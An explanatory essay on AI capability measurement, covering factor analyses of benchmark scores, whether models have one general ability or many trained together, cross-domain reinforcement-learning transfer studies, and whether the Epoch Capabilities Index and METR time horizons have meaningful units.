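A researcher who can choose among many kinds of factor analysis may pick one that gives a striking answer. Zhu tried to prevent this by writing down four hypotheses, with a pass mark for each, before looking at the data. Records on Zhu's own computer show that Zhu finished the plan 59 minutes before downloading the scores. Zhu made the plan public only afterwards, which is a weaker safeguard than registering it beforehand. Zhu does report the tests that failed.

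The data were scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a single model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. One compares models' attempts at professional tasks, another tests them on jobs done through a computer's command line, and the other two test them on using software tools to serve simulated customers, in one case at a bank. Buyers and regulators consult such benchmarks, so it matters whether they measure anything that ordinary tests don't.

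Zhu's first hypothesis was that the largest factor would have more than half of the common variance. It had 74.5 percent and passed easily.

The second concerned release date and had two parts. Date had to account for at least 30 percent of the variance in models' scores on that factor, and it accounted for about 50 percent. Adjusting for date also had to lower the factor's share by at least 15 points. The share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, or 14.9 points, so Zhu recorded a failure. The miss means little, because with so few models the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu also admits setting the 15-point threshold after misreading Kearns's result. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points.

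The third hypothesis was that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the adjustment for date. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, but so did a test of hard programming tasks and, less strongly, a test of general knowledge that penalises wrong answers. "Economic" would therefore be a poor name for that factor, which also correlated at 0.67 with one of the others.

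In the last test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven benchmarks, using either the model's average on those eleven or its scores on three factors. To avoid leaking the answer, Zhu calculated the factors without the hidden benchmark or the models being predicted. The average alone accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 81 percent. The gain was small but unlikely to be chance, and three factors also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks.

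This holds for linear methods, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The single average did better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which sort models through a series of yes-or-no questions. But the trees predicted less accurately overall and usually need more than 96 examples, so the linear result is more credible. Zhu also points out that when one economic benchmark was hidden, the other three were still among the eleven, so the test can't show whether economic benchmarks as a group contain information that the rest lack.

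Zhu found only one factor using parallel analysis, yet predicted better with three. Parallel analysis discards any factor no larger than chance could produce, and with 96 configurations that excludes quite a lot. A factor can be too small to pass this test and still improve a prediction slightly. So one number summarises most of the differences between these models, and a buyer who looks at the separate scores will learn a little more.

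### What is left after adjustment

The three studies that adjusted for date or size give these results:

| Study | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | date | first component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | date | first factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one configuration per model | date | first factor's share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |
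| Kearns | size | average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Adjusting for date or size shrinks the factor every time but never removes it. Among models of the same date or the same size, those that are better at one benchmark still tend to be better at others. Even Kearns's 0.48 is about as high as the average correlation between human mental tests, and in Krakauer's data the average after adjustment was 0.71. The invented table, where the relation between maths and coding reverses, therefore represents real models poorly.

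These adjustments are incomplete. A straight-line adjustment for date removes only steady progress, but scores have often risen in bursts. Two models released in the same month may also differ in how much their developers spent on them, which would raise or lower all of a model's scores together. Zhu adjusted for both date and computing power in the 58 configurations where computing power was known. The factor's share fell by 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 points for date alone. The smaller drop mostly shows how unstable such figures are in small samples.

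### Models and benchmarks that people choose

Psychologists can test a random sample of a population, but there is no natural population of AI models. Developers build each one to beat earlier ones, often on the same well-known benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues note that many of the 4,000 entries on their leaderboard are altered versions of a few original models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent cases. This doesn't necessarily inflate the general factor, since its share rose in Zhu's data when near copies were left out.

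Krakauer also suggests that correlations could come from shared training data, since developers all use much the same text from the internet. Shared text can produce correlations because models learn from different amounts of it. If they all learned from identical text in the same way, their scores would be identical and nothing would correlate. A web page about a bridge may contain history, geometry and good prose, so a model trained on more such pages will improve at several subjects at once.

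The choice of benchmarks also matters, because two benchmarks can agree as a result of how people built them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared tests of prejudice against different groups. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated much more closely than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, and the average correlations differed by 0.72. The difference was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

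Most benchmarks also resemble one another in a broader way, because their makers prefer written problems with answers that are easy to check. Zhu left out the only benchmark with pictures because too few models had a score on it. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models puzzles that required completing a pattern of shapes, the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint. But if benchmark makers had written as many picture puzzles as maths problems, the general factor might have been weaker, and adjusting for date or size would not reveal that.

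## Whether AI systems have one ability or many trained together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even after researchers adjust for release date or size. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve that one ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

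Benchmark scores can look the same whether AI systems have one general ability or many abilities trained together. Suppose four developers spend $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million on training one model each. If there is one general ability, suppose each million adds 2 points to a model's scores in both maths and coding. If maths and coding are separate abilities, suppose each developer spends half the money on each, and each million adds 4 points to the skill it is spent on. In both cases, the four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on both tests, and the correlation between maths and coding scores is 1.

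The two worlds produce different scores when someone changes one thing at a time. If the first developer spends another $10 million on maths alone, both scores rise from 20 to 40 in the deep world, but in the contingent world the maths score rises to 60 and the coding score stays at 20.

Burnham points out that AI has at some times resembled a collection of separate abilities and at others a single general one. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models, which had only learned to predict the next word of web text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

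### Claudiness

Burnham looked for signs of the contingent world in the variation that the general factor doesn't explain. In a principal component analysis of Epoch AI's benchmark scores, the first component captured about half the variance, and all its large weights were positive. The second gave positive weight to tests of working as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on this second component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

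The negative weights are less striking than they look, because the method requires the second component to be unrelated to the first. If the first has only positive weights, the second must have some negative ones. A "Claude-y" model may still be good at maths, but less good than its overall level would suggest. However, the method doesn't force models to group by developer, and this grouping fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, which did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

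Burnham thinks this is only weak evidence for the contingent world. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, and the models on the two lists date from 2025 or earlier. Burnham gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if one ability drove performance on every task. But what a model learns from that material might still carry over to other work.

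### Training a model in one subject

To distinguish one general ability from many trained together, several teams have trained a model in one subject and tested it in others. Most used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the Chinese model Qwen3-14B only on maths problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same model on maths problems from the same collection, and did the same with Google's Gemma 3. These are the scores before and after, in percent:

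| Test | Qwen (Huan) | Qwen (Cheng, Huang) | Gemma (Cheng, Huang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting false answers | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
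| Calling software tools | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Everything improves in the first column, as we would expect in a deep world. The second column starts from nearly the same point, but two of the results get worse instead of better. In the 2026 study, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside maths and Gemma on only four. After training on identical problems, Qwen got worse at calling tools while Gemma got better. A single ability that rose with maths training would not produce these results.

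The training method also matters. Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. Qwen's score in competition maths rose to 52.0, nearly as high as with reinforcement learning, but its scores fell to 21.9 in programming and 42.3 in following instructions.

Some of these losses probably reflect badly formed answers rather than lost ability. After the imitation training, Qwen scored 2.3 percent at spotting false answers, on a yes-or-no test where guessing would score about 50 percent. The model must usually have failed to give an answer that the marker could read. In one tool-calling question, the model had to request five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen made the right request and stopped. After maths training, it made the same request but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated itself, so it lost the mark.

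Gains can be misleading in the same way. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
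| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The maths results in the first column suggest one general ability, because every kind of training improved maths, and logic problems helped almost as much as maths problems did. The logic results suggest separate abilities that are trained together, because logic training raised the model's score on the logic test from 21 to 98 percent, while no other training raised it above 33 percent.

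The gains in the science column are weak evidence that the model learned any science, because it may have learned only to submit an answer. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. The model started at around 10 percent and reached 19.6 after maths training and 21.5 after logic training, both still worse than guessing.

The order of training also mattered. When a model trained on science was then trained on maths, its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 percent. A model trained on maths first and then science scored 40.8 percent in science.

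*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with six subjects and two sizes of model. The models improved at maths, coding and science after training in other subjects, but hardly improved at logic puzzles, reading tables or predicting what a program will do unless they were trained on those tasks directly. The researchers suggest that the models had already seen a lot of maths, code and science in their original training text, so almost any later training could bring out that knowledge. They cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at maths even when the rewards were random. If so, a gain in maths after logic training is weak evidence of a shared ability, since the model may only be making better use of maths it already knew.

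Logic puzzles that models have rarely seen are a harder test. In one kind, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Two small models that other teams had trained mainly on maths scored 1 percent or less on these puzzles. A model of the same size scored 39.4 percent after training on all six subjects, including puzzles of this kind.

The evidence for transfer from puzzles to maths is better. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, gave a small model further training on puzzles alone. The share of very hard maths problems it could solve in repeated attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved a model's algebra by 21.8 percent, although the model did poorly at the games themselves. Both results fit the idea that puzzles teach habits that are useful elsewhere, such as checking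 each step against the rules. But the gains were again in maths, so the models may partly have been drawing on what they already knew.

These experiments don't fully fit either of Burnham's worlds. Some of what a model learns carries over, and how much depends on the subject, the method and what the model had already learned. The experiments are limited evidence about the leading systems because they used small models and changed only the last stage of training. By then a model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text on every subject, and if there is a deep ability, most of it probably comes from that earlier training.

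The contingent world also allows broad models. When Cheng, Hao and their colleagues trained a model on all six subjects together, it generally did as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone. A developer can therefore build a broad model by adding one subject after another, at least with six subjects. Burnham expects that developers could keep raising scores on all the benchmarks this way for as long as they had the money, but would have to pay for each gain.

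### Achievement or intelligence

A pupil can do well in every subject by learning quickly or by having studied them all, and Ilić and Gignac left open which of these their general factor resembles. They do report an argument, which Gignac made earlier with Eva Szodorai, for calling it achievement rather than intelligence. The argument is that an intelligence test has to be new to the person taking it, and language models have had so much practice that few tests are new to them.

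Ilić and Gignac also describe a test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a unique set of IQ tests for a computer. At the first level, its makers could supply data and algorithms for the tests, as IBM had done for the quiz. At the second, the computer would have only the algorithms it came with and have to organise the information for itself. Detterman would count only success at the second level as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac think that language models have gone some way towards passing it, because developers know that they shouldn't train on the benchmarks. That is generous, since a developer can avoid the exact questions and still train on thousands like them.

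Burnham similarly proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it rise with scores on the others. But nobody outside the AI companies knows what a model was trained on, so outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for it.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment with no instructions, so it must work out both the goal and how to reach it. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 percent and people scored 100. These models already did very well on most other benchmarks, so the general factor did not extend to this one. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's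 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Such a fast rise could mean that a broad ability had improved enough to cover this task too. It could also mean that OpenAI had trained for this kind of task, since the benchmark had been public for about five months and was no longer unusual. The March result is therefore easier to interpret than the September one. Still, a system that can find its way through new environments without instructions is doing more than recalling memorised material, however its developers achieved this.

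### Giving machines tests made for people

Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, according to a 2024 study that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cites. But a machine may be able to solve these tests' puzzles without having the other abilities that go with that skill in people.

Most adults can repeat a string of about seven digits, and people who can repeat more also tend to do better on other mental tests, partly because the task takes attention. A language model has the whole string in its input and can copy out hundreds of digits, so we can't infer from its superhuman score that it will do well on other tests, as we would for a person. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and a test can have it for people but not for machines.

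Ilić and Gignac's data contain a hint of this. They had chosen their twelve tests to represent four broad human abilities, but a statistical model with those four abilities under a general factor gave impossible results. Two tests they had classed as reasoning, one about common sense and one about arithmetic, correlated at only 0.45, while the common-sense test correlated at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading. They admit that their reasoning tests were imperfect, so the results may reflect how they sorted the tests rather than a difference between people and machines.

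The most ambitious attempt to apply human categories to machines is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. This is where GPT-5's 57 percent comes from. The team described tasks for ten broad human abilities and gave each ability 10 percent of the total:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
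| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores in November. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed, without testing the model, that the later GPT-5.4 would beat 57 percent, especially on memory, but would not reach 100.

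A list of separate scores like this one is a capability profile, and it is more useful than the total. GPT-5 has full marks in maths and none for storing new memories. The nearest human equivalent is someone with severe amnesia, who keeps what they learned before an injury but can't retain anything new. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 percent for speed would earn 9 points towards general intelligence even if it could remember nothing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that an average lets strengths hide weaknesses.

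Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that the total could mislead, and recommend reporting the profile with it. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, but their total doesn't fit this comparison, because adding the scores lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. Multiplying the scores would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero, which describes a system that can do graduate-level science no better. The engine comparison also holds only if machines depend on the same abilities as people.

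Developers have partly made up for the missing memory by letting models read very long texts, such as a whole codebase, each time they start work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They are right that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and becomes impractical when a job lasts weeks. But people also rely on notes, and we don't consider an accountant less capable for keeping files. The workaround shouldn't count if we want to know whether a machine has the same parts as a human mind, but it should count wherever it works if we want to know what the machine can do.

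### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile "strange intelligence". Unlike a familiar intelligence, which thinks as we do, a strange one combines superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single subject, and makes mistakes that hardly any person would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example is a program that recognises objects in photographs. A change too slight for people to see can make the program mislabel an image. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, although critics had concluded that the programs had never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions. Two lines of the same length can look different to nearly everyone, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

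They conclude that neither one absurd error nor one excellent score is enough to show whether a system has broad ability. They are right about errors, provided the errors are isolated. A system that fails at most tasks of some common kind lacks that ability, however unusual its other abilities are. Unexpected errors are also more dangerous, because nobody is checking for them.

Among current models, a high score on one benchmark is decent evidence of high scores on similar ones, because the scores correlate strongly. It is much weaker evidence of how a model will do on tasks unlike those in any benchmark, as the first results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

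GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, performs unevenly across tasks. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), reports that it scored 97.6 percent on a set of extremely hard maths problems but 41.4 percent on a benchmark of office automation. Wu's explanation is that the model does best where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer.

GPT-6 Astra's scores also differ between kinds of work that sound alike. Wu reports that it scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer but 41.4 percent on a test of office automation. The office tasks may simply have been harder, so a person who did well on the first test might struggle with the second too. But anyone who had seen only one of the two scores would have misjudged the system.

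Breadth can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a general-purpose model that writes software and proves theorems could also design working proteins, which is usually done by specialised biology models. Its abilities would be broad, but they need not come from one underlying ability. If the developer had trained the model heavily on protein design, that training could explain the skill. If the model had instead worked out the designs from general chemistry and reasoning, that would be evidence for a more general ability. The proteins would work equally well in either case, so testing them would not show which explanation was right.

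## Whether AI capability scores have real units

AI models' benchmark scores correlate strongly, so we can usually use an overall score to tell which of two models is better. People who follow AI also argue about whether the latest model was a large or small improvement, and whether progress is speeding up. These questions have answers only if a given gap in scores means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. The two best-known scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They show very different patterns of progress over the same few years.

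### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A hard benchmark can't separate two weak models, because both score near zero, and an easy one can't separate two strong ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all 1,324 known scores. Two models that took different benchmarks still get comparable capability numbers, because other models took both benchmarks.

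The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, as in Celsius. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

That depends on the choice of curve. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve puts a model that scores 88 percent about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27 percent about 1 unit below. Suppose we use a straight line instead, which stops at 0 and 100 percent, and scale it to agree with the logistic curve at 27 and 50 percent:

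| Score | Position on the logistic curve | Position on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.1 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the step from 88 to 99 percent is bigger than the step from 50 to 88 percent on the logistic curve and less than a third as big on the straight line.

A logistic curve and a straight line fit the benchmark data about equally well. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Effective Altruism Forum, 4 August), points out that Ho and colleagues tried both. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4 percent of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8 percent. More data can sometimes settle which curve is better. Chess ratings were once calculated with a bell curve, which was replaced by the logistic curve because weaker players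 won more often than the bell curve predicted. For AI, the two curves differ most near 0 and 100 percent, where the scores are too noisy to show which fits better.

The table exaggerates the practical effect, because most models are tested on several benchmarks and score in the middle range on some of them. Lewis agrees that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and is more worried about how the benchmarks change. The index assumes that the curves for all benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

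The index began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning came out at about the same time, and Lewis estimates that their slopes were about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. So the index may have sped up partly because researchers started using tests that suited the new models. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since the data would look the same if progress really had sped up and the new tests happened to be steeper.

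### Ratings based on winning

Chess players have ratings, named after Arpad Elo, that depend on who beats whom. Leaving draws aside, the chance that player A beats player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives a 64 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. This is true for both beginners and grandmasters, so the points are equal units of winning odds. Researchers can rate AI models the same way by asking users which of two answers they prefer. They can also treat each benchmark question as an opponent and each right answer as a win, which turns the Elo formula into the Rasch model that psychologists use.

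Lewis accepts these units but doubts that they measure ability. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, their odds of a right answer are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so the first pupil's odds are 2.25 times as good. But nobody would say that the first pupil is 2.25 times as good at maths.

The odds also depend on the contest. If one player beats another in 60 percent of single games, that is a lead of 70 Elo points. If they play best-of-seven matches, the stronger player wins 71 percent of them, which is a lead of 156 points. The gap has more than doubled although neither player has improved. This matters little for chess players, because they agree on what counts as a game and care mostly about winning it. But there is no agreement about which contest would show how capable an AI model is.

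### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed a measure with a more familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated a model's time horizon until May 2026. Engineers made timed attempts at 228 software tasks, typically about four per task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each model then tried the tasks several times. METR fitted a curve on which the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon was the task length at which that chance was 50 percent. For GPT-4, this was about 4 minutes.

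By March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human task times could plausibly make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling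 time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they double. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's best engineers tended to get the hardest tasks.

A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do every kind of 27-hour task. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

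Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons predicted from the index with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google, for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because some real tasks are impossible or too vague to complete. If more than a fifth are, no model can reach 80 percent. Still, a gap this large shows that an hour on METR's tasks is a poor guide to an hour of ordinary research.

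### A straight line or an exponential

Ho and colleagues found that they could convert their capability numbers into time horizons fairly accurately:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Here are four models on the original scale, before Epoch AI stretched it, with the horizons that the formula gives:

| Model | Capability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
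| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The first step and the last are both 0.37 units on the capability index, but they are 11 minutes and 135 minutes on the time horizon. On a graph, the index rises in a nearly straight line from year to year, while the time horizon curves steeply upwards. Lewis argues that the two graphs show the same progress on different vertical axes, and that no theory establishes which axis is right.

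The choice can change which of two advances looks larger. Many people thought the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues estimated that the later jump was possibly twice as large as the earlier one, though they had little data on the early models. Lewis's figures, measured in hours, make it about 30 times as large.

Time has a true zero and equal units, but hours measure the length of tasks, and a model's ability need not be proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have added more ability than the whole earlier history of AI. The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because when a quantity doubles every 3.6 months, the latest 3.6 months always add as much as all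 the years before.

Lewis suggests that the exponential trend comes from people rather than from AI. As problems get harder for us, the time we need grows much faster than their apparent difficulty. An adult can answer a times-table question at once but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem from a doctoral exam. People also differ by large multiples on the same task. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired at tasks from maintaining METR's code, but few would call them ten times as able. If this is right, each doubling of the horizon is a roughly equal step in ability, and the exponential trend in the horizon reflects a linear trend in ability.

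This is plausible, but even on METR's own tasks, each doubling of task length doesn't add quite the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI based on which of 26 models had solved it. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

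Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities directly, in units of the odds of solving METR's tasks. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's axis, their graph looked almost identical to METR's. So METR's graph may really show ability at its particular set of tasks, with minutes and hours as labels.

### Two ways out

One way to avoid this problem is to talk less about overall capability. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a serious threat to computer security can count incidents and look at what insurers charge. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a companion essay on the same forum, recommends tracking particular milestones or comparing two models' outputs side by side. Lewis thinks economic figures may be the least bad summary of AI as a whole, because a dollar is a real unit of something people care about.

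The other option is to wait for a theory that defines a scale for capability, as thermodynamics did for temperature. AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists and the makers of early thermometers. They can reset a model and test it again, and it doesn't get tired. The error in predicting text also falls very regularly as developers use more computing power, and Lewis wonders whether computing power might play the part that the ideal heat engine played for Thomson. But different thermometers roughly agreed from the start, because most liquids expand almost evenly when heated, whereas the scales for AI differ in their whole shape. AI researchers also have no reference point like the freezing point of water to check their scales against.

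A reader of the essay replied that even the kelvin isn't obviously the correct scale. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so a logarithmic scale would be better for some purposes. Units are always equal in some particular respect. Kelvins are equal in the heat that an ideal engine exchanges, and nobody expects every one-kelvin change to be equally difficult or important. Units of the index are equal in the odds of doing well on benchmarks, if the logistic curve is right, and hours are equal in human working time. People go wrong only when they read either scale as measuring amounts of capability in general.

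### Adding people to the scale

Ranking models by a single score also has limits. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they used one because it was the simplest place to start. No single number can correctly rank both people and models on certain abstract picture puzzles and on graduate-level science questions. Most people do nearly perfectly on the puzzles and little better than chance on the science questions, while many models do the reverse.

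Researchers outside Epoch AI therefore built a version of the index with four abilities, and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most. In August 2026 the results were:

- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** the best models were above every group of people, though the tests reward wide recall more than doing science.
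- **Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles):** the best models had probably passed average adults but were still below experts.
- **Agentic capabilities (long practical tasks):** the best models were just reaching the level of skilled non-specialists.
- **Older question-and-answer tests:** people were ahead, but nobody had given these tests to the newest models.

The four abilities predicted held-back scores much better than one number. But only 6 percent of the possible scores existed, so the researchers had to build in assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything. Without them, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. Even with them, four runs out of ten put the best models below average adults on abstract puzzles. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3. Four is therefore a convenient number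 of abilities rather than a discovery. The units of each scale also still depend on the logistic curve.

### Claims that need only an order

Many claims about AI progress depend only on the order of scores, so they stay true however we stretch the scale. Examples are that one model is better than another, that a model has outscored human experts on some test, or that it has crossed a regulatory threshold. Lewis agrees that the index is good enough to show that a higher-scoring model will probably do better.

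Forecasts can also remain testable when the scale changes. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that in January 2026 she predicted a longest horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. We can check this prediction without knowing whether 24 hours represents twice as much ability as 12.

Ho and colleagues' trend has also held up well so far. In October 2025 they put the best models at about 2.75 units, rising by 0.55 units a year. Their formula then gives a horizon of about 33 hours for October 2026, or 23 to 52 hours across their range for the yearly rise. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, on a partly different set of tasks.

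A forecaster has to choose a scale on which to extend the trend, and the extrapolation can mislead even when the scale has a real unit. One reader of Lewis's essay calculated that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on its trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### Claims that need equal units

Anyone who says that AI progress has sped up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, is comparing gaps in capability. We can tell from a ranking of the models alone which gap is bigger only when one gap contains the other, as the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-5 contains the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

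Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind. It is met only if the company observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In November METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate rests partly on the index.

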